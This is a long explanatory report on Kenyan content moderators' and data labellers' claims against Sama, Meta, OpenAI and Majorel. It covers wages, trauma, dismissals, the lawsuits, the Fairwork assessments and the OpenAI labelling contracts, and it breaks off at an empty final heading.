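# How Sama, Meta, OpenAI and Majorel answered the claims of Kenyan data workers

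## The companies, the workers and the claims

Since 2022, people in Nairobi who moderated Facebook posts or labelled data for AI systems have accused four companies of mistreating them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were the clients. Sama and Majorel are outsourcing firms, which hire workers to do other companies' work under contract. The workers' complaints include low pay, psychological harm, unlawful dismissal and blacklisting. The companies have answered partly in the press and partly in Nairobi's Employment and Labour Relations Court.

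### Who hired whom

Sama, formerly Samasource, has its headquarters in San Francisco and ran its Nairobi hub through a Kenyan company, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. In February 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, announced that it would work with Sama to open its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi, according to *Kenya*, a case summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies. The centre served eastern and southern Africa, so Sama needed speakers of many languages and brought in moderators from across the continent. Many held work permits tied to the job and some were refugees, according to the moderators' petition, as recorded in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an early ruling in their lawsuit.

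Much of the companies' reply relies on the chain of contracts. Annpeace Alwala, Sama's vice-president for global service delivery, described it in a May 2023 affidavit, which the court summarised in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). According to Alwala, Meta Platforms, Inc. outsourced moderation to Sama's parent company, the parent subcontracted it to the Kenyan company, and the Kenyan company employed the moderators. On this account, Meta and the Kenyan company have no direct legal relationship. But by the court's summary, Alwala also swore that the Kenyan company had itself entered into two contracts with Meta, one for moderation and one for annotation (data labelling). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and only the contracts could settle which is right.

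The moderators say their work came through Meta's own review software, SRT, and that Meta wrote the rules they applied and set their targets. They also say their wages came from Meta's money, adjusted for each person's performance. In their petition, they call the outsourcing firms "mere conduits". Alwala accepted that the work ran on SRT and followed Meta's policies, but swore that Sama's managers, not Meta's, tracked and controlled the moderators.

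Majorel, a Luxembourg firm, took over Meta's content moderation at the start of 2023, when Sama gave up the work. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* describes Majorel Kenya recruiting moderators while Sama was announcing plans to lay off more than 200 of its own. The French outsourcing group Teleperformance bought Majorel later that year, but the lawsuit still names Majorel Kenya Limited. Sama continued labelling data for Meta until 2026. Losing that work led it to announce 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was winding down altogether, according to a letter to creditors that Perrigo saw and reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

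OpenAI's connection with Nairobi was briefer. It used Sama for data labelling in 2021 and 2022 and had no part in the Facebook contract.

### What the work involved

Content moderation means reviewing users' posts and removing those that break a platform's rules. One Ethiopian moderator said he had 60 to 70 seconds for each decision and went through hundreds of items in an eight-hour shift (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Mahlet Yilma, who moderated posts in Amharic, swore to the court that the instruction for a video was to watch the first and last 15 seconds, then decide whether it stayed up. She said her daily load was 500 to 1,000 items, with a target of 60 seconds or less for each.

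Sama called those figures impossible and denied that it considered speed when judging performance. The low end of Yilma's range fits the target she described better than the high end. Five hundred items in eight hours allows about 58 seconds each without breaks, which is close to that target, while a thousand allows about 29. The man Hellerstein interviewed is one of the people suing, so he is not an independent source.

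What the workers saw is less disputed. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who reviewed posts in Amharic and Tigrinya during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, said dismembered bodies and people burning alive made up most of a day's work.

Data labelling is a different job from content moderation, and Sama told the court that it called for different qualifications and tools. A labeller marks text, images or video so that an AI system can learn from them. For OpenAI the material was text. A language model learns from vast amounts of writing, much of it from the internet, and can reproduce the abuse in it. A list of banned words makes a poor filter, since a threat may contain none of them and a medical page may contain several. So developers collect thousands of passages and have people mark each one as hate speech, sexual abuse, violence or harmless. They then train a second program on the marked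 examples to estimate the category of a new passage. That program can screen what a chatbot writes, or remove harmful text from the data for the next model. Because people have to read the passages to mark them, a labeller who never sees a Facebook post may spend the day on much the same subject matter as a moderator.

### Six claims and their targets

Daniel Motaung was the first to take these complaints to court. Sama recruited him from South Africa in 2019 and fired him the same year. He and other current and former employees told their stories to TIME magazine in February 2022, and he filed his lawsuit that May.

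According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he alleges that Sama's recruitment adverts used titles such as "call centre agents" and gave no warning of disturbing material, and his suit treats this as forced labour and human trafficking by both Sama and Meta. Yilma's evidence in the later suit is similar. She answered an advert in April 2019 for Amharic-speaking call-centre agents, received an offer letter dated 23 April for the post of "Content Moderator", and flew from Ethiopia to Nairobi four days later without knowing what the title meant. Sama answers that the letter named the job, that training included samples of the content, and that recruits were free to turn the work down. Her complaint could stand even if all of that is true, because the training took place after she had moved to another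 country.

Sama, Meta and OpenAI all face claims of low pay and poor psychological care. Moderators make the pay claim against Sama, which paid them as little as $1.50 an hour, according to TIME, and against Meta. Motaung wants the court to extend the pay scale of Meta's own employees to outsourced moderators. Former labellers also complain of low pay for their work for OpenAI. The moderators told the court that they needed medical, psychiatric and psychological treatment "in place of 'wellness counselling'".

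The claim of punishment for organising is first a claim against Sama. Motaung led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union in 2019, and Sama then dismissed him, writing that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook "at great risk", according to a MediaWell extract from TIME's report. Sama has said that it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Sama's stated concern about Facebook gives Motaung's account some support but does not rule out Sama's. Motaung argues that Sama acted as Meta's agent, so the claim extends to Meta too.

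The moderators also challenge the redundancy of 2023. Redundancy is dismissal because a job has ended, and section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act 2007 sets the procedure. The moderators call the redundancy a "sham" that Meta orchestrated and Sama carried out to get rid of 260 people after one of their former colleagues had gone to court. According to the June 2023 ruling on Kenya Law, they complain that the notices Sama sent on 10 and 18 January were in substance termination letters, with no proper notice period or consultation. This is narrower than the claim in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, which says they allege that Sama never issued a redundancy notice.

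Only one of the six claims, blacklisting, is made against Majorel. Blacklisting means refusing to hire people because of where they worked or because they organised. The moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, and that Majorel complied. Majorel denies retaliating against anyone.

### The union and the lawsuits

In May 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them. Hellerstein calls this a "drive to create" a union, which is safer wording because a vote alone does not give a union legal standing or an employer's recognition.

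The union's claims concern conditions and rights across the whole trade, including at companies not mentioned in any of the lawsuits, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, while a litigant's claims concern a particular contract, dismissal or illness. The union is not a party to the moderators' case, which began two months before the vote; the labour body listed there as an interested party is the Central Organization of Trade Unions. Campaigners' statements are separate from both the union's and the litigants' claims. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called in November 2026 for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

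Three lawsuits carry the workers' claims.

| Case | Begun | Who is suing | Whom they are suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung case (Petition E071 of 2022) | May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, for himself and for other current and former moderators | Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited; Meta Platforms, Inc.; Meta Platforms Ireland Limited |
| Moderators' case (Petition E052 of 2023) | March 2023 | About 185 moderators whom Sama was dismissing | The same three companies and Majorel Kenya Limited |
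| Smart-glasses case | 2026 | About 30 former Sama workers | Meta and Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited |

Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the Court of Appeal's judgment, lists the parties to the first two cases. Motaung's petition is dated 9 May 2022, and he filed it the next day. The moderators' petition is dated 17 March 2023, and they filed it on 20 March. The documents disagree on the number of moderators, so it can only be given as about 185. The April 2023 ruling on Kenya Law gives 43 original petitioners and 183 who joined on 13 April, but its heading lists only 183 in all, and the Court of Appeal counts 133 late joiners.

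Neither case has produced a final judgment on these claims. The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

The newest suit concerns labelling for Meta, including footage from its smart glasses. Muthoni appears to cover it in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, where an employee code-named MAE accuses Meta and Samasource Kenya EPZ of abuse, intimidation and dismissing those who would not comply. A separate American class action about the same glasses concerns people they recorded, including bystanders who never owned a pair, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026).

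OpenAI was not sued in any of the three cases. The claims against it came through the press and a 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament. (Kenyan courts also call a constitutional lawsuit a petition.) A petition to parliament asks lawmakers to look into a matter and does not oblige a company to file a sworn defence. Sama, Meta and Majorel have all filed affidavits in court, while OpenAI's account comes from statements to reporters.

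### The $1.6 billion

Many reports give a sum for the moderators' case. Hellerstein wrote in 2023 that the moderators were suing Meta for $1.6 billion, and DW repeated the figure in September 2024. But Nothias's 2026 overview, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, links the figure of 1.6 billion to a different case, as a restitution fund for victims of hateful content on Facebook.

That case is *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (Kenya Law, 2025), Petition E541 of 2022, which is before the High Court rather than the labour court. Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, brought it with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was murdered after a viral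 post identified him as Tigrayan.

In his headings, Nothias gives the moderators' case the name of Motaung's suit and gives the hate-speech case the name *Arendse*, which is the name of the moderators' case. This looks like a slip in the headings only, since his footnotes cite *Arendse* correctly. The cases are easy to mix up because the same Nairobi law firm, Nzili and Sumbi, acts in all three that he covers, with support from the British non-profit Foxglove.

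The courts' summaries of the two petitions do not show which one the $1.6 billion belongs to, because neither gives a sum. According to the June 2023 ruling, the moderators asked for their jobs, fair hiring, medical care and immigration papers, with damages as an alternative. Split among 185 people, $1.6 billion comes to more than $8 million each. The Sh3.6 billion that Muthoni reports for 30 workers comes to Sh120 million each, or a little over $900,000 at about 130 shillings to the dollar. Size is only a rough guide, but the larger figure fits a fund for the victims of a war better, and Nothias is probably right to place it there.

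## Sama's defence of its pay and psychological support

Sama published its main defence in February 2022, in a website post called "What TIME got wrong". The post answered Perrigo's *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022), which was based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and on payslips, contracts and emails. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook's contractor's response to allegations of low pay & poor working conditions* (2022) reproduces the opening of the original post. Sama later retitled and updated the post, so the version now on its site mixes replies to the first allegations with claims about later years.

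### Sama's case

In the updated version, Sama (2022) says that it paid moderators three times Kenya's minimum wage and twice the living wage, which is enough for a worker and dependents to live a basic but decent life. It says staff also received healthcare, a pension plan, travel expenses and food subsidies. Moderators had health insurance from their first day, including cover for mental health. They had regular individual and group counselling and could book extra one-to-one sessions at any hour. The offices had rooms for meditation, prayer and nursing. Sama capped moderators' week at 37.4 hours and required them to take an hour and a half of meal and wellness breaks a day.

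The best outside evidence for Sama is a randomised trial that MIT researchers published in 2021. By Sama's account, people it trained and put in its hiring pool later earned more than a control group, and women in the programme earned 60% more than women in the control group. Because people were assigned at random, the programme probably caused the difference. This counts heavily in Sama's favour for anyone choosing between it and the other work available. But the trial tested training and access to Sama's jobs in general, so it has little bearing on whether the pay was fair for watching killings all day.

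Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, had defended its pay on different grounds in a 2018 BBC interview, which Perrigo quotes. She said it was critical not to pay wages that would "distort local labor markets", and that paying substantially more "would throw everything off". The usual reasoning is that an employer who pays far above the going rate draws skilled people out of other useful jobs, leaves smaller firms unable to compete, and hires fewer people on the same budget.

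Janah made the argument before the Facebook contract, and it fits moderation badly. About 200 moderators are too few to affect wages in a city the size of Nairobi, and Sama had to recruit many of them from abroad for their languages. Two weeks after the first article, Perrigo (2022) reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* that Sama had raised moderators' pay by 30% to 50% in March 2022. By then, Sama evidently thought it could pay much more.

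Sama calls it "completely inaccurate" to suggest that anyone joined under false pretences. It says that recruiters were trained to show sample content from the first interview, and that Sama arranged travel home for anyone who found the job was not for them. But Sama told Perrigo that it had changed its hiring process since 2019 to "be more transparent about what to expect". The account on its website gives no dates, so it may describe the later process.

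Other recruits describe "call centre" adverts, but Sama may well have given Motaung the right job title without fairly warning him about the work. In *How a man from the Free State came to take on Facebook* (2023), Motaung writes that he applied to be a content moderator and had no idea what that was. He told Perrigo that he thought it meant removing false information, and that Sama did not explain what he would be watching until he had reached Kenya and signed a non-disclosure agreement.

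Sama has not moved far from this defence. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) still reports Sama's response that the allegations are "disappointing and inaccurate". Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, expressed regret in August 2023 about having taken on moderation, according to Newser's *Moderator of Facebook Content* (2023). Digital Watch's *Outsourcing firm Sama regrets moderating disturbing Facebook content in East Africa* describes this as acknowledging a misjudgement. However, Sama has not conceded that the pay or the counselling was poor.

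### Foxglove's reply and Motaung's dismissal

Foxglove, which supports the moderators' lawsuits, replied within days in *Sama's response to TIME's exposé on Facebook moderators*. It complained that Sama's post of more than 1,200 words contained "basically zero denials" of Motaung's charges about the organising drive and his dismissal. Sama's only answer to those charges was that "there was never a strike". TIME had reported that workers threatened to strike but called it off.

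Foxglove is right about the dismissal, and Sama's updated post still does not mention Motaung. But the complaint does not apply to the whole post, because Sama denied underpaying people and misleading recruits.

Perrigo, who gives the fullest account, reports that Motaung and his colleagues formed a WhatsApp group in July 2019 that grew to more than 100 members. Motaung drafted a list of demands, including double pay for everyone, and a warning that the group would strike if managers did not engage within seven days. The group, which called itself the Alliance, presented the list on 30 July. Within days, two executives flew in from San Francisco and Sama suspended Motaung.

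Sama told him that colleagues had accused him of bullying and coercing them into signing. He calls the accusation ridiculous and suspects Sama pressed people into making statements against him. Three other participants told Perrigo that one of the visiting executives made them choose between leaving the Alliance and losing their jobs. Sama says the executives came to meet everyone in person and address their concerns, but it did not comment on the allegations of intimidation.

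Motaung's dismissal letter, dated 20 August 2019, cites gross misconduct for acts that "could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion". It also mentions the risk to the relationship with Facebook, his leadership of the Alliance and his advice to colleagues not to attend one-to-one meetings with managers. He says he was drafting the papers to register a union at the time. Kenyan law protects employees from dismissal over "past, present or anticipated trade union membership", so it also matters whether he was trying to form a union.

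The letter is the best evidence for Motaung's side because in it Sama wrote that he led the group and gave that advice, both ordinary parts of organising. The bullying charge depends on what his colleagues said and how Sama obtained their statements. If he did threaten people, Sama had a reason to discipline him, whatever its other motives.

Another Alliance member, Jason White, says Sama fired him in 2020 after he kept questioning tax deductions and work permits. He says a manager had first offered him two months' salary to stop talking about pay and conditions. The formal charge was unauthorised contact with a Facebook employee. White had emailed the employee to ask whether Sama was exploiting its staff. Sama did not answer Perrigo's questions about White.

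### What the moderators earned

Facebook moderators reportedly took home $1.50 to $2.20 an hour. The $2.20 figure refers to two groups at different times. Neither figure covers the labellers on the OpenAI project.

| Figure | Whose pay | Before or after tax | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1.46 an hour | Kenyan moderators, early 2022 | After | Cash pay, with no relocation bonus |
| About 60,000 shillings ($528) a month | Moderators from abroad, early 2022 | Before | Cash pay and relocation bonus |
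| About $2.20 an hour | Moderators from abroad, early 2022 | After | Cash pay and relocation bonus |
| About $2.20 an hour | The lowest-paid moderators after the March 2022 rise | After | Cash pay, with the extra 20,000 shillings a month |
| Three times the minimum wage, twice the living wage | Moderators, according to Sama | Not stated | "Wages"; Sama does not say whether bonuses count |
| About 2.5 times the minimum wage | The average Sama employee, according to the MIT researchers | Not stated | Pay and benefits |

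The hourly figures exclude insurance and other benefits, so they understate what Sama spent on each person. However, Kenyan moderators complained in 2019 that they had not yet received the medical insurance Sama had promised. Sama says moderators' benefits began on day one.

Sama's claim that it paid three times the minimum wage and the $1.46 figure can both be true, because the minimum was so low that three times as much was still low pay. The foreign moderators earned 60,000 shillings before tax and took home about 50,000. The lowest-paid moderators also took home about 50,000 after Sama raised their pay by 20,000, so they must have been earning about 60,000 before tax, up from about 40,000. A third of 40,000 is a little over 13,000 shillings, close to the legal monthly minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi at the time.

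Perrigo and Sama are probably describing the same working week, one with breaks included and the other without. Perrigo assumed a 45-hour week, which matches a 2019 contract, while Sama says it capped the week at 37.4 hours. Adding an hour and a half of breaks a day, over five days, brings Sama's figure to 44.9 hours. Leaving out the breaks would raise the hourly rate from $1.46 to about $1.76.

### The dispute over counselling

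Both sides agree that Sama employed counsellors, but they disagree about whether moderators could use them and whether they helped. Most of the moderators who spoke to Perrigo distrusted the counsellors, and some said they had to "beg" for the weekly hour of wellness breaks that Sama was meant to give them. Motaung attended sessions about once a week and found them useless. A former counsellor said that managers, not counsellors, decided who could take a break, and repeatedly refused requests because of concerns about productivity. Sama says it trained team leaders to accommodate requests for counselling so that moderators could ask without fear of repercussion.

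The counsellor is a single anonymous source, but had worked inside the system and was not seeking damages as a moderator. Documents also support the counsellor's account. Sama told the court that it did not consider speed when judging performance, yet Perrigo saw several performance reviews that measured moderators against a target time per item. In one email, a manager scolded a moderator for spending too long logged in without moderating. Under that sort of pressure, taking a break could count against a moderator even when Sama's policy allowed it.

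The same problem affects a safeguard that Meta cites, the option to blur images or turn them black and white. One moderator told Perrigo that he did not use it because he might misjudge a blurred image and lose marks. Moderators had to make the correct call at least 84% of the time.

Sama says it revisited its mental health support after the 2019 complaints and gave team leaders more coaching. When Motaung left, Sama offered him another month of counselling, as it did to everyone who left, but he declined. After the January 2023 job cuts, it offered 12 months of mental health support, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The labour court later made an interim order on medical care.

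### The psychiatric examinations

Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined moderators for the lawsuit. Their lawyers filed his reports on 4 December 2024. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people in the claim volunteered for assessment, and that he classed 81% of those 144 as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Meta declined to comment on the reports and Sama did not respond.

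The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that Kanyanya examined 140 former moderators, and quotes his affidavit. He saw them about a year after they had stopped moderating and thought many were "still in a precarious emotional state". Many cried as they described what they had seen. They told him they had reviewed graphic material for eight consecutive hours a day, and sometimes up to ten.

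Some accounts give higher figures than the 81%. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that more than 140 people were diagnosed with severe PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. Martha Dark of Foxglove told CNN that the work had traumatised "100 percent" of those tested, a figure that may include people with milder conditions.

The people examined chose to sue and then chose to be examined, so the 81% cannot be taken as the rate among all Facebook moderators in Nairobi. But self-selection alone cannot account for the result. About 117 of the 144 people examined had severe PTSD. If all of them were among the 260 moderators whom Sama made redundant, at least 45% of that workforce had severe PTSD.

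That calculation depends on the diagnoses, which a psychiatrist made for one side of a lawsuit, partly from what the claimants told him. The claimants had money at stake, since according to The Citizen they are asking for Sh50 million each (about $385,000) for mental distress, as part of a total claim of Sh25.9 billion. That total is about $200 million, much less than the $1.6 billion in some reports.

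The cause is harder to establish because Kanyanya had no comparison group, such as Sama's data labellers, and no examinations from before the moderators started work. Some moderators were refugees, others had family in a war zone, and all had lost a job. But some symptoms closely match the work. Stockwell describes one moderator who had nightmares about material from the job, and another who came to fear dotted patterns after seeing an image of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand. These symptoms make it likely that the work harmed at least some people, but they don't show how many of the 117 cases it caused.

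The examinations also cannot show whether Sama's counselling was any good, because some material may cause PTSD however good the support is. Testing the counselling would require comparing moderators who saw similar material but received different support. If the diagnoses are sound, though, many moderators were still seriously ill a year after leaving, and whatever care they had received had not been enough.

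### Fairwork's two assessments

Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, has assessed Sama twice. Its researchers first visited in April and May 2023, just after Sama stopped moderating content at the end of March. Their scores help test Sama's broader claims about itself as an employer, but because of that timing they cannot settle how it treated Facebook moderators between 2019 and 2023.

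Fairwork awards up to ten points, two each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A missing point means the researchers lacked evidence that a company met the standard, which does not necessarily mean they found a breach.

Sama asked for the first assessment, but did not fund it and had no veto over the findings. For *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) conducted 46 interviews and visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda. They reached some workers through Sama and others without its knowledge. At first Sama appeared to meet none of the standards. Workers described unpaid overtime, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear", and many were on contracts of one or three months, so a manager could drop someone by not renewing their contract. Sama had publicly committed to paying everyone a living wage, but Cant and colleagues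 found that it treated the figure as a guideline and could pay substantially less.

After seeing these findings in August 2023, Sama promised 24 changes. It raised base salaries to its living-wage figure, an increase of up to 15% for about 4,000 workers. It also agreed to make 12-month contracts the default. Senior managers said they had not known how widespread the one-month contracts were. Sama also set out a clear route to outside psychological and psychiatric help, which suggests the route had been unclear before. It scored 5 out of 10, partly because of those promises.

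The score fell to 3 in the second report, published in December 2025. Sama agreed to take part, but did not grant access to its sites or approve a company-wide survey. Fairwork (2025) instead interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and a public call. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to come forward, and a survey would have been the obvious way to check for this.

The lower score does not by itself mean that conditions got worse, because this time Fairwork gave no points for promises that had not changed practice. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 promises from 2023. Contracts had improved and now lasted as long as the project, but Sama had not made one year the default. Sama lost one point because casual workers had no paid leave or health insurance, and another over the living wage.

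In August 2025 Sama raised its salary floor in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. It says it bases the floor on the Anker methodology, a standard way of estimating a living wage. Fairwork objects that Sama left dependents out of the food costs, which are usually a poor household's largest expense. The objection is strong, because a living wage is supposed to support dependents too. Fairwork found that the floor was below independent estimates that include dependents, and workers described living "hand to mouth" and relying on loans.

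The floor can also be used to roughly check Sama's claim that it paid moderators twice the living wage. In early 2022 the lowest-paid moderators earned 40,000 shillings before tax, about 1.3 times the 2025 floor. After the pay rise they earned 60,000, about twice the floor. Prices rose between 2022 and 2025, so the real ratios were somewhat higher. By Sama's own measure, the claim looks about right for the period after March 2022 but doubtful for the lowest-paid moderators before then, when Sama first made it. Both ratios would be lower if the measure included food for dependents.

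Workers told Fairwork that unpaid overtime had continued, because meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Some said managers pressed them to work unpaid under threat of dismissal. They also feared losing their next contract if they complained. Sama had adopted a policy protecting the right to join a union but had not recognised any independent workers' body. One worker said that free speech existed "on paper but not in practice".

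Sama made or promised 22 further changes during the second assessment. It now counts compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time, and it keeps new mothers off night shifts for at least five months after they return to work. Those changes address specific complaints, and Fairwork credits them as tangible improvements. Sama also promised not to consider complaints when deciding whether to renew contracts, and to share yearly figures on how it handles them. It was still putting those safeguards in place when Fairwork finalised Sama's score in October 2025, and by November 2026 the company was winding down.

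## Sama's contracts with OpenAI and Meta and why they ended

Sama stopped labelling text for OpenAI in 2022 and moderating Facebook in 2023, and says it chose to end both. Meta ended a large data-labelling contract with Sama in 2026. Workers lost jobs or pay each time, and some dispute the reasons the companies gave.

### The OpenAI contracts

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers did the labelling, with one team for each subject. Perrigo (2023) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and anonymous interviews with four of the workers.

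OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the labellers were juniors who took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, about a ninth of that rate. The senior staff who checked their work could take home up to $2, a little under a sixth. Sama disputed these figures and said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it declined to say which roles earned close to $3.74.

Sama also said the $12.50 "covers all costs", including infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of labellers, checkers and team leaders. This is a fair point, because the ratio of wages to the client's rate does not measure Sama's profit. But Sama gave no breakdown of these costs. Its highest wage was 30% of the rate, and a junior's take-home pay was about 11%.

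In 2024 Sama again defended its pay, this time as a fair wage for the region, in CBS News' *60 Minutes* report *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker, rejected the argument that $2 was enough for a Kenyan if the same job would pay $30 in the United States. Sama's defence is weak even by local standards. When the OpenAI labellers were at work, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than a junior labeller took home. This comparison is slightly unfair to Sama, because the minimum wage is a pre-tax figure and take-home pay is not.

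### Targets, counselling and responsibility

| Question | Workers | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did labellers have to read? | 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift | 70 passages in a nine-hour shift | It set no productivity targets |
| What counselling did they get? | Rare and unhelpful sessions; two people had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | It had understood that Sama offered individual counselling |
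| Who was responsible for pay and care? | Wambalo told CBS News that client companies should know how the work affects people | Its hourly rate covered salaries and benefits | Sama managed both |

Without breaks, a labeller would have just over two minutes per passage to meet a target of 250, and nearly eight to meet Sama's figure of 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so a labeller could finish 250 only if most were short. Sama paid commission partly for speed, so 70 could have been the minimum and 150 to 250 the pace that labellers felt they had to keep up.

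Workers told CBS News that Sama pushed them to finish faster than its clients required, which Sama denies. They said finishing a six-month contract in three months could leave them without pay for the other three. Wambalo said the reward for fast work was a bottle of soda and two pieces of chicken. However, OpenAI paid by the hour, so Sama had little to gain from rushing its labellers unless the contracts also fixed the amount of text to be labelled.

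Sama said its staff were entitled to counselling, but all four workers said that pressure to be productive made sessions rare, a complaint similar to one Facebook moderators had made. One of the four said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions.

OpenAI said its "previous understanding" was that workers could also refuse any task without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content, and that specially trained people would handle sensitive material. It did not say it had checked any of this. It is doubtful that workers could refuse tasks without penalty, because junior workers received a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, on top of basic pay of $170. Those who moved to other work stood to lose nearly 30% of their pay, before commission.

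OpenAI could reasonably leave payroll and counselling to Sama, which ran the workplace, but OpenAI chose the passages and knew what it was asking people to read. In March 2022 a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark a story as sexual violence if the rape victim in it later seemed to respond willingly. Perrigo found the question in a document but no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

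### The image project

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some of the images were in the category "C4", OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality or graphic violence.

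Sama said the agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. It said its East Africa team raised concerns right away and the company immediately ended the pilot. Sama also said that the staff handling the client had not put the request through the proper checks, and that it had dismissed people and tightened its vetting.

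OpenAI called it a miscommunication. It said it never intended anyone to collect C4 images, did not need them for its filters, and told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt. OpenAI first confirmed receiving images that included C4, but said in a follow-up statement that it had not opened the files and so could not confirm whether they contained any. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had initially relied on Sama's labels.

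The additional instructions would show who was at fault, but neither company has released them. If OpenAI requested C4 images in them, "miscommunication" is a poor description. If OpenAI only listed its categories, Sama's staff could have misread the list as an order. Sama also says it acted right away, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it sorted, delivered and billed for the sample.

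### Why Sama dropped OpenAI

Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI within weeks, eight months early. It told Perrigo that it did so because of the illegal image categories. But a 2023 press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a Sama spokesperson saying the company wanted "to focus on our core competency of computer vision data annotation solutions". Computer vision is AI that interprets images and video, so a move towards it could explain dropping the text contracts but not a project about images.

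Workers heard other reasons. One said that in late February Sama's human resources staff told workers the company did not want to expose them to such content again. Four said managers blamed TIME's article about Facebook moderators, published on 14 February. On 17 February, Gonzalez wrote to senior executives: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Sama also lost at least one other client, the Lufthansa subsidiary zeroG, because of the article.

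The image project and the article came in the same month, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more, and both probably played a part. Concern for staff is less convincing as the main reason, because Sama kept moderating Facebook for another year. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, nearly 20 times as much as the OpenAI contracts, so leaving OpenAI was a much cheaper way to respond to bad publicity.

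Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". OpenAI and Sama both said that OpenAI never paid the full $200,000 because the contracts ended early. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000.

In July 2023 former labellers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama, and to have the law treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). OpenAI responded to the petition in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. Sama denied that it had offered little psychological support, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*. When 60 Minutes asked about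 conditions in 2024, OpenAI and Meta said they were committed to safe working conditions, fair wages and access to counselling, but this general commitment did not resolve the dispute over the 2021 contracts.

### Leaving Facebook moderation

On 10 January 2023 Sama announced that by March it would give up content moderation and all its work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. It called this a "strategic decision" to focus on computer vision and said it had spent the past year helping clients move their work elsewhere.

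Meta also described the decision as Sama's. "We respect Sama's decision to exit the content review services it provides," a spokesman told Bloomberg (2023), adding that Meta would make sure its ability to review content did not suffer.

The cuts left several people without work permits, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The year of mental health support that Sama offered would be much less useful to someone who had to leave Kenya, unless Sama could provide it abroad.

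Gonzalez went further in a BBC interview, which MyJoyOnline republished, that August, saying she regretted taking on the Facebook contract. She said Sama would no longer accept work moderating harmful content, and that moderation had never made up more than 4% of its business. She did not concede that Sama had dismissed anyone unfairly.

### Was the redundancy retaliation?

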